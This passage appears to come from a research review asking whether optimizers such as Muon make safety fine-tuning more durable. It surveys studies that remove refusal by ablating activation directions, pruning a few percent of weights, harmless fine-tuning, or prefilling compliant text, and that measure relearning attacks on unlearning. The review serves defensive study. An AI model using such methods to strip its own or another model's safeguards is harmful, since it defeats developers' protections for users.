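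Even when every step is flat, the average step can still depend on the size of the gradient. Suppose a single weight has a true gradient of 1, with random noise that varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 10. With only one weight, flattening keeps just the sign, so every step is +1 or −1. The positive sign comes up slightly more often, and the average step is about 0.08. If the true gradient is 0.1, the average is about 0.008. The average step is therefore proportional to the gradient, as it would be without flattening.

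Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Does Muon Precondition?*, prove a version of this for whole matrices. Let $\bar G$ be the true gradient and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise, which they assume to be equal in all directions. When the noise is much larger than the gradient, the average step of Muon without momentum is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[UV^\top\big] \approx \frac{c}{\sigma}\,\bar G ,$$

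where $c$ depends only on the size of the matrix. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate would have the same average step. In a numerical test on 8 × 8 matrices with unequal singular values, the average stayed within a few percent of this formula.

Under these conditions, the part of the total change that follows the true gradient keeps the gradient's uneven spectrum, and the spread comes from the noise. If the true gradient stays roughly constant, the part that follows it grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. The total change from a short, noisy run would therefore look more spread out than that from a long one, for reasons unrelated to the behavior developers want to train.

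Real gradient noise is not equal in all directions, since much of it comes from which examples happen to be in the batch. To study this, Chen and colleagues analyze a simple memory that learns to match queries with answers, where some pairs are more common than others. If a rare pair is absent from a batch, its gradient is zero, and Muon without momentum makes no progress on it. For a memory with two pairs, they derive the batch size above which the model learns both at the same rate:

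$$B = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the frequency of the rarer pair. If that pair makes up 1% of the data, the threshold is 69 examples. With a batch of 32, the common pair's score grows about 2.6 times as fast as the rare pair's.

Momentum reduces sampling noise by averaging gradients over batches. At the common setting of 0.95, it reduces the noise as much as a batch 39 times larger would, if the weights change slowly. The threshold comes from a model far simpler than a transformer, so it can't be used to choose a batch size. But fine-tuning often uses small batches, and a type of harmful request that is rare in the safety data may gain less from Muon's equal-sized update directions than the formula $UV^\top$ suggests.

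### How much the exact shape matters

*Spectral Allocation* tests whether Muon trains well because its updates have a flat spectrum, in which case departing from that spectrum should hurt. It measures how large a step can be taken in each direction before the training error stops falling, using text outside the batch that produced the gradient. This limit is smallest for the top direction, about five times as large for the second, and several times as large for most of the rest. Muon uses the same step in every direction, so its step is about right for the top direction and too short for most of the others.

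SAMuon, a variant from the same paper, keeps the top direction at Muon's scale and enlarges the rest. In models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, it reached Muon's final error with 13% to 24% less training text, although each configuration had only one run. Stable rank would barely change between the two optimizers. If all 768 singular values are 1, the stable rank is 768. If the top direction's value stays at 1 and the other 767 rise to 5, the stable rank is 767.04, even though the top direction's share of the squared size has fallen by a factor of almost 25.

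Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Muon is Not That Special*, test optimizers whose updates are much further from a flat spectrum. Their optimizer Kaon keeps the gradient's singular directions but replaces the singular values with random numbers. In training runs with a small GPT-2 model, it closely matched Muon. They also tested Freon, which multiplies the gradient by $(GG^\top)^{-c}$. Values of $c$ around two-thirds, between Muon's one-half and the full inverse, did about as well as Muon. At $c = 2/3$, singular values of 100, 10 and 1 become 0.22, 0.46 and 1, so the direction that was weakest in the gradient holds 79% of the update's squared size.

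Some suppression of the top directions seems necessary. When Shumaylov and colleagues removed the largest singular values and left the others unchanged, training went better than with plain gradient descent but not as well as with Muon. They attribute Muon's success to step size. In a simplified regression model, gradient descent made more progress than Muon when each used its best step size, but gradient descent's best step size varied widely from one step to the next, while Muon's stayed nearly constant.

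Qi and colleagues found that partly flattening an update's singular values worked better than flattening them fully. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters for 200,000 steps, using four degrees of flattening. Among the optimizers that use only momentum, the best one took the fourth root of each singular value, which leaves the dominant directions somewhat larger than the rest. Muon, which flattens fully, tolerated a wider range of learning rates but ended slightly behind. When applied to Adam's updates, mild flattening made little difference and full flattening made the results worse.

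In Qi and colleagues' runs, Muon had no significant advantage over Adam. *Spectral Allocation* reports an advantage at the same model size, with a final validation loss of 3.16 for Muon and 3.21 for AdamW. Qi and colleagues attribute their disagreement with earlier reports mainly to tighter controls. They gave Adam a separate learning rate for matrices, as is usual for Muon, and left out weight decay and other stabilizing techniques. They also suspect that Muon amplifies noise in the weak directions, but their evidence is indirect.

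Part of Muon's extra spread probably comes from details of individual batches, and two other findings support this. Shumaylov and colleagues observed that gradients from different batches agree most in the middle of the spectrum. In *Spectral Allocation*, steps along the weakest directions reduced the error considerably on the batch that produced them, but most of this gain disappeared on other text.

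The best shape differs across these experiments, but every successful update reduces the dominance of the top direction. Pretraining performance is otherwise little help in choosing a spectrum for safety training. For the same three singular values, the fourth-root update puts 71% of its squared size into the strongest direction, while Freon's puts 79% into the weakest. Both kinds of update train language models well. If durability depends on where the change lies, the two kinds could differ greatly in how easily an attacker can reverse them.

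### Weights after pretraining

The difference in stable rank between the optimizers persists in the finished weights, but it is much smaller than in single updates. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained the small GPT-2 model on the OpenWebText collection of web pages, once with AdamW and once with Muon. The stable rank of the weights, averaged over all linear layers, was 66 with AdamW and 115 with Muon.

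For comparison, a matrix of random numbers with GPT-2's width of 768 has a stable rank of about 192, and the model's wider layers would start higher. Both optimizers therefore end with weights more concentrated than random ones. Muon's weights are about 1.7 times as spread out as Adam's, even though its individual updates are more than ten times as spread out by the earlier estimate. This fits the argument that training increasingly determines the shape of the total change.

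The optimizers also affect the activations. Liu and colleagues found that models trained with AdamW have sparser activations, especially at the inputs of layers, meaning that fewer coordinates carry most of the size. This matters for fine-tuning because they approximate forgetting by

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \Delta W\,x\rVert^2\big],$$

the average squared change in a layer's output on activations $x$ from the pretraining data.

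If an Adam step changes each weight by at most $\eta$, it can change each output by at most $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute values in the activation $x$. For an activation of length one, that sum is 1 if the activation is concentrated in a single coordinate and about 28 if it is spread evenly over 768 coordinates. Adam's bound is therefore smaller for sparse activations, which Adam-trained models tend to have. Muon limits how much the whole update matrix can stretch any activation, so its bound depends on the activation's length but not its sparsity. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer causes the least forgetting, but they assume that actual updates come close to these worst-case bounds.

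### Switching optimizers for fine-tuning

Their experiments support the prediction. They fine-tuned both GPT-2 models on math, code and general instructions, measuring learning by the error on the new task and forgetting by the error on OpenWebText. They tried many learning rates for each optimizer and compared the best tradeoffs between learning and forgetting. In every case, the optimizer used in pretraining gave the better tradeoff. Llama 2 7B, which its developers pretrained with AdamW, showed the same pattern on math, but the researchers had no Muon-pretrained model of that size for the reverse test.

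*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports the same mismatch in two models with 561 million parameters, one pretrained with Adam and the other with Muon. The researchers fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table gives perplexity as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning. It includes LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

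| Fine-tuning method | Muon-pretrained model | Adam-pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| All weights, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

The best learning rate was also lower with a mismatched optimizer, which suggests that strong updates do more damage. During full fine-tuning on math, Llama 2 7B learned less and forgot more with Muon than with Adam. Its accuracy on grade-school math problems was 57.4% with Muon and 61.7% with Adam. Its average accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 63.5% before fine-tuning to 55.4% with Muon and 56.8% with Adam.

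The two optimizers also moved the weights by different amounts, so the flat spectrum may not be the cause of this damage. On math, Muon's total change was 2.4 times as large as Adam's. On a set of general instructions, where the mismatch made almost no difference to the scores, it was only 0.8 times as large. The researchers had chosen each learning rate for the best task score, not for equal distance. They also report that the cosine distance from the original weights was 5.6 times as large with Muon on math, but this isn't independent evidence. For small changes, cosine distance grows with the square of ordinary distance, and squaring the unrounded ratio behind the 2.4 figure gives about 5.6.

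Because of this mismatch, safety-training results from one base model may not carry over to another. Most open models were pretrained with Adam. If developers then fine-tuned them with Muon under a fixed disruption budget, they might have to stop earlier or take smaller steps than with Adam, which could weaken the safeguards even if spreading the updates helped. For models pretrained with Muon, Adam would be at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 among recent models that use variants of Muon, so both situations now occur. A fair durability experiment would include base models of both kinds.

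Muon may also change what a model learns from a small dataset. Liu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of normal text and text with the words in random order, which a model can learn only by memorizing it. Given 128 tokens of scrambled text, the Muon-trained model predicted the next one correctly 65% of the time, compared with 56% for AdamW and 33% for gradient descent. On normal text, Muon scored lowest at 89%, followed by AdamW at 90% and gradient descent at 93%. The runs ended at different training errors, so these results don't compare equally trained models. Still, refusal datasets are small, and a model that memorizes particular prompts instead of learning what they have in common would refuse new ones less reliably.

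### LoRA limits the spread

LoRA limits how far any optimizer can spread a change. It adds to the frozen weights a matrix

$$\Delta W = \alpha\,BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The product has at most $r$ non-zero singular values. With the common choice of $r = 8$, the change to a layer with 4,096 directions can use no more than eight of them, whichever optimizer trains it. Safety training through a small LoRA therefore gives a whitening optimizer little room to do what the spreading claim describes.

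Muon still has an effect within this limit. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* tracked $A$ and $B$ while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on math, code and general instructions. Their stable rank was about 6 to 7 with Muon and 3 to 5 with Adam, out of a possible 8. Of these measurements, this one is closest to the change safety fine-tuning would make, because it covers only what fine-tuning added.

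But the weight change is the product of the two matrices, and its singular values can be more or less even than those of either factor. Suppose $A$ and $B$ each have singular values of 1 and 0.5, which gives each a stable rank of 1.25. If their strong directions line up, the product has singular values of 1 and 0.25 and a stable rank of 1.06. If the strong direction of each lines up with the weak direction of the other, both singular values of the product are 0.5 and its stable rank is 2.

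LoRA also narrows the mismatch. In the smaller Adam-pretrained model, it shrank the gap between the optimizers by 78%, but mostly by making Adam worse, as the table shows. The results for Llama 2 7B on math are more favorable to Muon, whose accuracy rose from 57.4% to 59.6% with LoRA, while Adam's fell from 61.7% to 59.6%. In tests of ranks up to 512, Muon kept up with Adam at low and moderate ranks but fell behind at high ones. This is consistent with the researchers' view that less constrained updates disturb the pretrained weights more, although a higher rank allows both larger and more widely spread changes.

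In the Llama experiments, LoRA with Adam forgot less old knowledge than full fine-tuning with Adam, but it also learned less math. Liu and colleagues show that lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning likewise reduces both forgetting and learning. For every LoRA checkpoint in their GPT-2 experiments, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that forgot less and learned at least as much. Developers who want to spread a safety change widely while preserving other behavior may therefore do better with full fine-tuning, a matched optimizer and a low learning rate.

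### Robust features are not robust weights

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) might seem to support the durability claim more directly. The researchers pretrained image classifiers with 11 and 22 million parameters and language models with 124 and 354 million, then tested them on corrupted images and text. The models trained with Muon consistently did better than those trained with Adam. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's hidden states also separated the right answer from the wrong ones by a larger margin in the Muon-trained models.

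This kind of robustness concerns changes to the input while the weights stay fixed. If corruption adds an error $e$ to a layer's input, the output becomes

$$W(x+e) = Wx + We .$$

An attacker who fine-tunes the model changes the weights instead:

$$(W+E)\,x = Wx + Ex .$$

In the first case, the trained weights determine how much damage the error does. In the second, it depends on $E$, which the attacker's training selects for its effect on the chosen inputs. Corruption such as blur or misspelling is not selected for its effect.

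A larger margin could still help a little. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score $w \cdot x$ is positive, and an attacker lowers the score on a harmful request $x$ by gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. Each step reduces the score by $\eta \lVert x \rVert^2$, so doubling the initial score doubles the number of steps the attacker needs. But Ruan and colleagues measured margins for recognizing objects in images and predicting the next word in a text, not for deciding whether to refuse.

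Ruan and colleagues' second main finding may even count against durability. Muon-trained models adapted better to new tasks, both when the researchers trained only a classifier on top of a frozen image model and when they fine-tuned a whole language model. A fine-tuning attack also adapts the model to a new task, so features that transfer easily might help the attacker. The researchers link this transferability to hidden states that spread information over more directions. This spread is a property of activations across many inputs, and it doesn't show that a later safety change to the weights would also be spread out.

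### Where this leaves the spreading claim

None of these experiments trained a model to refuse harmful requests or to unlearn anything. The pretraining data were web text and images, and the fine-tuning data were mainly math, code, general instructions and standard classification tasks. For such data, there is strong evidence that Muon spreads individual updates more than Adam does, but weaker evidence that it spreads the total change from fine-tuning more, because that evidence comes from the two LoRA factors and from pretrained weights, where the difference was less than twofold.

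Safety training could depart from this pattern in either direction, since its runs are often short and its data narrow. Testing the claim would take little more than two fine-tuning runs, one with Adam and one with Muon, that start from the same model, use the same refusals, and move the weights equally far. One could then subtract the original weights from each result and compare the singular values of the differences.

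## Observations: where ordinary safety training sits in a model

Researchers looking for the source of refusal in safety-trained chat models have reached different answers. Some found one direction that controls it, others found that a few percent of the weights do, and others found no separate safety region. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "direction", which can refer to a model's activations or to its weights.

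### Directions in activations and directions in weights

A direction in activations is one way in which a layer's activation vector can vary. A direction in a weight change is a pair of vectors, one for the input and one for the output, as in the singular value decomposition. Suppose that a layer computes $y = Wx$ and that the model refuses whenever $r \cdot y$ exceeds a threshold, where $r$ is a fixed vector. Safety training that adds $\Delta W$ to the layer changes this refusal score by

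$$r^\top \Delta W\, x .$$

As in the first section's example, $\Delta W$ can be as evenly spread as the identity matrix while refusal depends on the single direction $r$. Finding one refusal direction in the activations therefore doesn't show how widely safety training changed the weights. Nor does a rank-one weight change imply a single direction in the activations, because later layers can turn its output into activity along many directions.

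### One refusal direction, then several

The best-known early result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), which studied the difference between each model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Chat models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions gave unsafe answers when the direction of this difference was removed from their activations, and refused harmless instructions when it was added.

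Later work found more than one such direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) suppresses the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including those based on safety, lack of ability and unclear requests. Each category has its own direction, but steering a model along any of them produces much the same tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of internal features, with extra features that shape the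 style of each category.

Even when refusal relies on several directions, the others may not compensate if one is missing. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026), four chat models answered at most 2.5% of harmful requests when intact, and between 60% and 92% when a single direction was missing.

A model can have two refusal directions without either being a backup for the other. Suppose that in a toy model each direction adds 1 to a refusal score. If the model refuses only when the score exceeds 1.5, removing either direction stops refusal. If the threshold is 0.5, the model still refuses after losing one of them.

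### Small regions of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched the weights of Llama 2 Chat for parts that matter for refusals but not for ordinary answers. About 3% of the weights fit this description, as did about 2.5% of the ranks (fewer than 100 of the 4,096 output directions of a weight matrix). Removing either region raised attack success from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% in the intact model.

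Separating safety from ordinary ability took deliberate effort, because the output direction that mattered most for refusals also mattered for language in general. Accuracy fell to 38% when that direction was removed. Safety and ordinary ability overlapped less in the feed-forward (MLP) parts than in the attention parts.

These figures measure how little of a model has to be removed before it stops refusing, not how much safety training changed it. Training might alter every weight a little and still leave refusal dependent on a few of them, so the 2.5% figure does not measure the update spectrum.

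Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the critical weights preserves refusal when the rest of the model is fine-tuned on harmless instructions. With ten examples, freezing two-thirds of all weights reduced attack success from 53% to 23%. With 50 examples, attack success was 91% whether they froze nothing or almost half of the weights, and freezing two-thirds only lowered it to 85%. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism.

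This result weakens the durability claim, which relies on the parts of the safety change that an attacker doesn't modify. In this experiment, the model stopped refusing even though the weights most important for refusal were unchanged.

### No separate safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) took five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, and computed the singular directions of the difference. They did the same for versions they had trained only on safe responses. If the leading directions were specific to safety, later fine-tuning on harmful answers should move the weights along them more than fine-tuning on math does.

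For both useful and harmful data, the leading directions captured about as much of the new weight change's squared size as the same number of random directions would. The leading directions had somewhat stronger effects on both useful and harmful behavior, but the difference was small. When the researchers kept only the part of a harmful update that lay in the top three-quarters of the directions, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.56 for random directions.

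The researchers then compared the dominant directions of the different weight changes. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with math fine-tuning, not with the alignment change it undoes. The findings also held for a model whose only safety training was direct preference optimization.

The first comparison matters most for durability because it shows that later fine-tuning affected the leading directions of the safety change about as much as the remaining ones.

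Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety region in the activations either. Harmful prompts from two datasets did not always resemble each other more than they resembled math prompts. A single direction could still control refusal, because the comparison covers the directions that hold most of the activations' squared size, and the refusal direction may hold very little of it. For example, if activations typically measure 10 along a direction that all prompts share and 1 along the refusal direction, the refusal direction holds only about 1% of the squared size.

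### How sensitive refusal is to weight changes

Neither the size of a weight change nor its spectrum shows how strongly behavior depends on it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured this dependence. They paired 100 harmful prompts with refusals and computed, for each weight matrix, the gradient $s_i$ of the log probability of the $i$-th refusal. They then averaged the outer products:

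$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i s_i^\top .$$

This matrix, the safety Fisher, approximates the curvature $F$ from the theory section, but uses written refusals instead of text sampled from the model. Each eigenvector is a direction in weight space. When its eigenvalue is large, a small step in that direction changes the probability of refusing a lot. Guo and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness.

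Before the researchers' own safety training, refusals already depended on fewer directions than answers to science questions did. The top direction accounted for 49% of the sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. In the next-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. Part of this gap may come from the data, since GPT-4o wrote the refusals and refusals tend to resemble one another more than science answers do.

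The researchers then trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on 10,000 refusals, which lowered the sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Next they fine-tuned it on 100 harmless instruction examples, and attack success rose from zero to 60%. The sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the feed-forward output back into the model's main stream of activations. For science questions, the sharpness of that matrix rose only 1.2-fold.

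Guo and colleagues interpret this as a routing failure. They suggest that safety training mainly teaches the model to refuse when it recognizes harm, and that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognition and refusal without erasing the recognition.

The rise in sharpness could be a result of lost refusals instead of their cause. When a model chooses between two words, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the chosen word's score is $1-p$. If the probability of refusing is 95%, the square of this gradient is 0.0025. At 83% it is 0.029, nearly 12 times as large. The safety Fisher therefore grows whenever refusals become less likely, whatever the reason. The same arithmetic could account for the earlier hundredfold drop, which matches a rise in the probability of refusing from 50% to 95%. It does not explain why the sharpness rose only in the last layers, so the location of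 the rise is more informative than its size.

One of the causal tests is also weaker than it looks. Copying the aligned model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model recovered 96.9% of the lost margin between refusing and complying. But only a normalization and the readout into words follow that layer, so the copy would recover nearly all of the margin wherever in the model the damage had occurred.

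The recovery experiments better support the routing account. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero, and so few examples could hardly have taught the model what counts as harmful. But the damage extended beyond refusal. The Llama model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63% to 47%, where guessing scores 25%. In a Qwen model, knowledge accuracy fell only from 74% to 69%, while attack success reached 68%.

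### The Alignment Instability Condition

If refusal depends on so few directions, fine-tuning on unrelated data should rarely affect it. A random weight change puts about $d/n$ of its squared size into $d$ sensitive directions out of $n$. With 10 sensitive directions and 17 million weights, this is less than a millionth. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that fine-tuning starts out harmless but follows a curved path into the sensitive directions.

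Let $\theta^*$ be the weights after safety training and $F$ the Fisher matrix for refusal at that point. Let $P$ be the projection onto its top $d$ eigenvectors, $q$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and $J$ the matrix that describes how $q$ changes as the weights move. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the $d$-th eigenvalue of $F$ is at least $\lambda$, and all smaller ones add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
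2. Initial orthogonality: $\lVert Pq \rVert \le \varepsilon$, so the first step barely touches the sensitive directions.
3. Curvature coupling: $\lVert F^{1/2} P J q \rVert \ge \gamma$, so the gradient turns toward those directions as training proceeds.

The argument assumes gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the weights move at velocity $-q$. Their acceleration is then $Jq$, and after a short time $t$

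$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,q + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Jq .$$

Initial orthogonality makes the first term nearly zero inside the sensitive subspace. Curvature coupling guarantees that the second term moves the weights there by at least $\gamma t^2/2$, in units of sensitivity. The loss of refusal is half the square of this movement, so it is at least $\gamma^2 t^4/8$, and doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

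A loss with two weights shows how the path of fine-tuning can bend toward a weight that affects refusal. Let the fine-tuning loss be $x + xy$, and let refusal depend only on $y$. At the origin, the gradient points along $x$, so a check of the first step would find no effect on refusal. As training pushes $x$ down to $-t$, the slope along $y$ also becomes $-t$, so $y$ grows as $t^2/2$.

The proof of the fourth-power law has a gap. The formula for the loss of refusal is an approximation whose error can be as large as the cube of the distance moved. That distance grows in proportion to $t$, so the error can be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The law holds in examples like the one above, where there is no cubic error, but the proof does not establish it in general.

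Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. The Fisher eigenvalues fell off steeply, as low-rank sensitivity requires, although a matrix built from 100 examples can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues in any case. They also measured how much each final weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from those that did not, but it did not clearly separate them with LoRA. They did not measure curvature coupling, the new element of the theory, because it required too much computation.

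The experiments also cast doubt on the claim that damage is unavoidable. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or math problems.

The theory assumes gradient descent, so a whitening optimizer could violate initial orthogonality. Suppose the fine-tuning gradient has singular values of 100 and 1, and only the weaker direction is sensitive. Under gradient descent, the sensitive part makes up 1% of the step's length. Muon gives both directions the same size, which raises that share to 71%. If someone later fine-tunes a safety-trained model with Muon, refusal could weaken from the first step. This prediction follows from the update rule, but Springer and colleagues did not test it.

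### A preserved landscape

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, they infer that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior to less influential regions of the weights without erasing it. In six models, they compared the loss on each of 330 harmful instructions before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.995, but it never exceeded 0.55 for the fine-tuning task or for general instructions. They also mapped how the loss of a Llama 3 8B model varies around its weights, and found that fine-tuning changed the curvature pattern by 1.5% for harmful content and by 20% for general text.

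Both of Bach and colleagues' measures are correlations, which ignore overall scale, so this result does not necessarily contradict the 11-fold sharpening that Guo and colleagues found. If fine-tuning multiplied the curvature by 11 everywhere, the measured difference would be zero. The two groups also studied different quantities, one the loss on harmful text and the other the probability of a refusal.

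A preserved landscape is equally compatible with the Alignment Instability Condition, which in its simplest form treats the sensitive directions as fixed and describes how the weights move across them. A model can lose its refusals if its weights move far enough, even if the landscape does not change.

Bach and colleagues used the preserved structure to repair models. They took the gradient that makes harmful text less likely and multiplied it by an approximate inverse of the curvature, which they measured mainly on data where the model's behavior should stay the same. This is close to the full-inverse step from the theory section, except that the statistics come from other text. The repaired models gave harmful responses to between 0% and 3% of test prompts, with little loss on the fine-tuning task. Such a step can evidently restore refusals, but these results don't show that the repair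 would survive another round of fine-tuning.

### Training refusal to have backups

Coalson and Hong tested directly whether redundancy protects refusal. In each of ten training cycles, they identify a direction that refusal currently depends on, then train the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones unavailable. A second objective keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. The method changes the training objective and does not prescribe an optimizer.

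The researchers applied the new method to five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and attacked each with six jailbreak methods. Average attack success fell from 28% to 1.6%. Latent adversarial training, the best of four other defenses, lowered it to 2.1%, and the difference between the two was just short of statistical significance. But models with latent adversarial training complied with 78% of harmless requests, compared with 88.5% under the new method.

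Coalson and Hong trained a second version of Llama 3 8B, making only the newest direction unavailable in each cycle so that the model could keep relying on older ones. When all ten identified directions were missing, attacks succeeded 1% of the time against the fully trained version and 97% of the time against the second. Both versions ended up with several directions that could trigger refusals on their own, so the protection came from training the model to refuse without the earlier directions.

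The backups have limits. A new search of the finished Llama 3 model still found a refusal direction whose removal raised attack success to 17%. The same model answered more than 83% of harmful requests when an attacker supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. Five of its ten directions were almost inactive on ordinary harmful prompts, so it is unclear how the model refuses without the other five.

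A weight change confined to 128 directions per matrix was also enough to produce redundancy in activations. In two of the models, Coalson and Hong compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 128, and attack success differed by no more than about 0.6 percentage points. The results support redundancy against jailbreaks and missing directions, but the durability claim remains open because none of these tests involved fine-tuning a defended model to see whether its refusals would last.

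### Why Adam may not be the cause

The optimizers used to train these models are only partly documented, so it is hard to tell whether Adam caused the concentration of refusal, even though it was the default when most of the models appeared. Llama 2's developers pretrained it with AdamW, and Bach and colleagues used AdamW for fine-tuning. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Springer and colleagues name the optimizer they used for fine-tuning.

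Even if Adam trained every one of these models, similar refusals could produce the concentration by themselves. Suppose that all refusals begin with the same words and give a layer the same output gradient $g$. The gradient of the weight matrix is then

$$\sum_t g\,a_t^\top = g\,\Big(\sum_t a_t\Big)^{\!\top},$$

which has a single direction, however varied the prompts are. The signs of an outer product are themselves an outer product, so Adam's first step, which keeps only signs, has one direction too. Muon cannot add directions that the gradient lacks. Real refusals differ from one another, but the more alike they are, the less room any optimizer has to spread the change.

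Guo and colleagues found the concentration in their Fisher measurements before their own safety training began, so the optimizer they used for that training can't have caused it. Adam could still have contributed to it during the model's earlier training. To show that, researchers would need a counterpart trained with Muon on the same data and with the same safety objective. Comparing Llama with a Muon-pretrained model such as Kimi K3 would not isolate the optimizer's effect, because the two also differ in size, data and safety training.

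## Theory: why some weight changes are easier to reverse

Spreading a weight change over more directions makes it more durable only if later fine-tuning reverses changes along some directions much more slowly than others. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that relearning quickly reverses changes along a model's dominant directions but barely affects those along minor ones. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, which would explain why it is so easily reversed. Their experiments cover only unlearning. The algebra applies to any change in a linear layer, including one from refusal training, but it relies on assumptions about the attacker that may not hold for refusal training.

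### Change and recovery in each direction

Xiao and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and a forget set of statements about hazardous cybersecurity. In each of the model's 32 layers, they recorded the feed-forward output for every token of the forget set and computed the principal components. These are perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, sorted by how much the outputs vary along them. The first few accounted for most of the variance.

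Let $h_o$ be such an output in the original model, $h_u$ the output after unlearning, and $h_r$ the output after a relearning attack. Two ratios describe what happens along $v_k$:

$$\text{change}_k = \frac{|(h_u-h_o)\cdot v_k|}{\sum_j |(h_u-h_o)\cdot v_j|}, \qquad \text{recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u-h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u-h_o)\cdot v_k}.$$

The change ratio is the share of the total movement that falls along $v_k$. The recovery ratio is 1 if relearning fully restores the original value and 0 if it restores nothing. If unlearning moves a value from 4 to 0 and relearning brings it back to 3, the recovery ratio is 0.75.

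The researchers unlearned with gradient ascent, which raises the training error on the forget set. Most of the weight change was along the leading components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along those components, but much less of the change along the minor ones. The same pattern appeared with three other unlearning objectives, with a quarter of the forget set, and with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 64. The figures for the minor components are less reliable because the recovery ratio divides by the original change, which is close to zero for those components.

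### Why unlearning changes dominant directions most

Xiao and colleagues derive both patterns from a linearized model, in which the weights change so little that a text's representation $h$ responds in proportion. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the representation of text $x$ with respect to the weights. An unlearning step on text $x_t$ changes the weights by $-\eta J(x_t)^\top r_t$, where $r_t$ is the gradient of the unlearning loss with respect to that text's representation. The representation of another text $x'$ then moves by

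$$\Delta h(x') = -\eta\, J(x')\,J(x_t)^\top r_t \approx -\eta\kappa\, r_t .$$

The approximation replaces the product of the two matrices with a constant $\kappa$ times the identity. This is a strong simplification because it implies that a step on one text shifts the representation of every other text by the same vector.

Now suppose that unlearning pulls each representation toward a small random target unrelated to it. Then $r_t$ is the difference between the representation and its target, so it varies along $v_k$ about as much as the representations do, with variance $s_k^2$. If each of $T$ steps uses an independently chosen text, the squared movements add up:

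$$\mathbb{E}\big[((h_u-h_o)\cdot v_k)^2\big] \propto T\,s_k^2 .$$

This is Theorem 1, apart from a small noise term. If two directions have variances of 100 and 1, the ratio of their squared changes is 100 to 1 and the ratio of their absolute changes is 10 to 1. The change ratios use absolute values, so they are about 91% and 9%.

The theorem models unlearning as a random walk, in which steps partly cancel, and omits any constant push. RMU, a common unlearning method, pushes all representations toward one fixed random vector. Over many steps, this push becomes larger than the random part, and its direction depends on the chosen vector, not on the variance. RMU still showed the same concentration in the measurements, so the evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

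A similar result holds for the weights without the constant $\kappa$. Each token adds a term $g a^\top$ to the weight change, and this term maps an input direction $v_k$ to $g\,(a\cdot v_k)$. If the output gradients $g$ are unrelated to the activations $a$, the squared size of the change along $v_k$ is again proportional to $s_k^2$, which here is the variance of the layer's inputs along $v_k$.

### Why relearning restores them first

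Theorem 2 gives the recovery after $T$ relearning steps as

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1-\exp(-c\,s_k^2\,T),$$

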